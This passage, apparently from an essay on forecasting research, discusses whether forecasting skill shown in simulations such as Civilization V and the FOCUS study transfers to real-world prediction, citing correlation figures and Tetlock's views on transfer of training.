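Comparisons between simulated and real scores have the same limit, because the real scores are for forecasts of things that happened. Li and colleagues report correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 between their overall score and three real-world forecasting leaderboards, but each comparison included only four to six models. When they pooled the leaderboards, the correlation was 0.73, about the same as the 0.76 between their score and a general index of AI capability. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 with a real-world benchmark across 30 models. The most important comparison would be between counterfactual skill in a game and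 counterfactual skill in the world, but nobody can make it because the second has no score.

Opinions about transfer in people are mixed. Don Moore, a psychologist who studies overconfidence, told Quartz that overcoming it in one area doesn't guarantee overcoming it in another. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, Tetlock called the transfer of forecasting training between subjects modest and recommended practising on problems close to the ones that matter. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he called it a "leap of faith" to expect that people who reason well about simulated worlds will do better in the actual one. But he pointed out that Civilization V, like the real world, has tangled causes, choices that are hard to undo and some randomness.

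Researchers could make the simulations more like real forecasting problems. They could give forecasters a single history and no practice runs, as in an AI-risk tree, and introduce a change that the old rules don't cover, such as a new kind of player that learns. They could then select the best forecasters and methods in one simulation and test them in a very different one. If the selected forecasters did no better than the rest in the second simulation, there would be little reason to trust them about the real world, where nobody can play out every branch. The results from FOCUS are encouraging, because the superforecasters won three of the five Civilization V rounds and every round of the other simulations. But those simulations ran on fixed code, and the team could prepare for Civilization V by watching 50 games.
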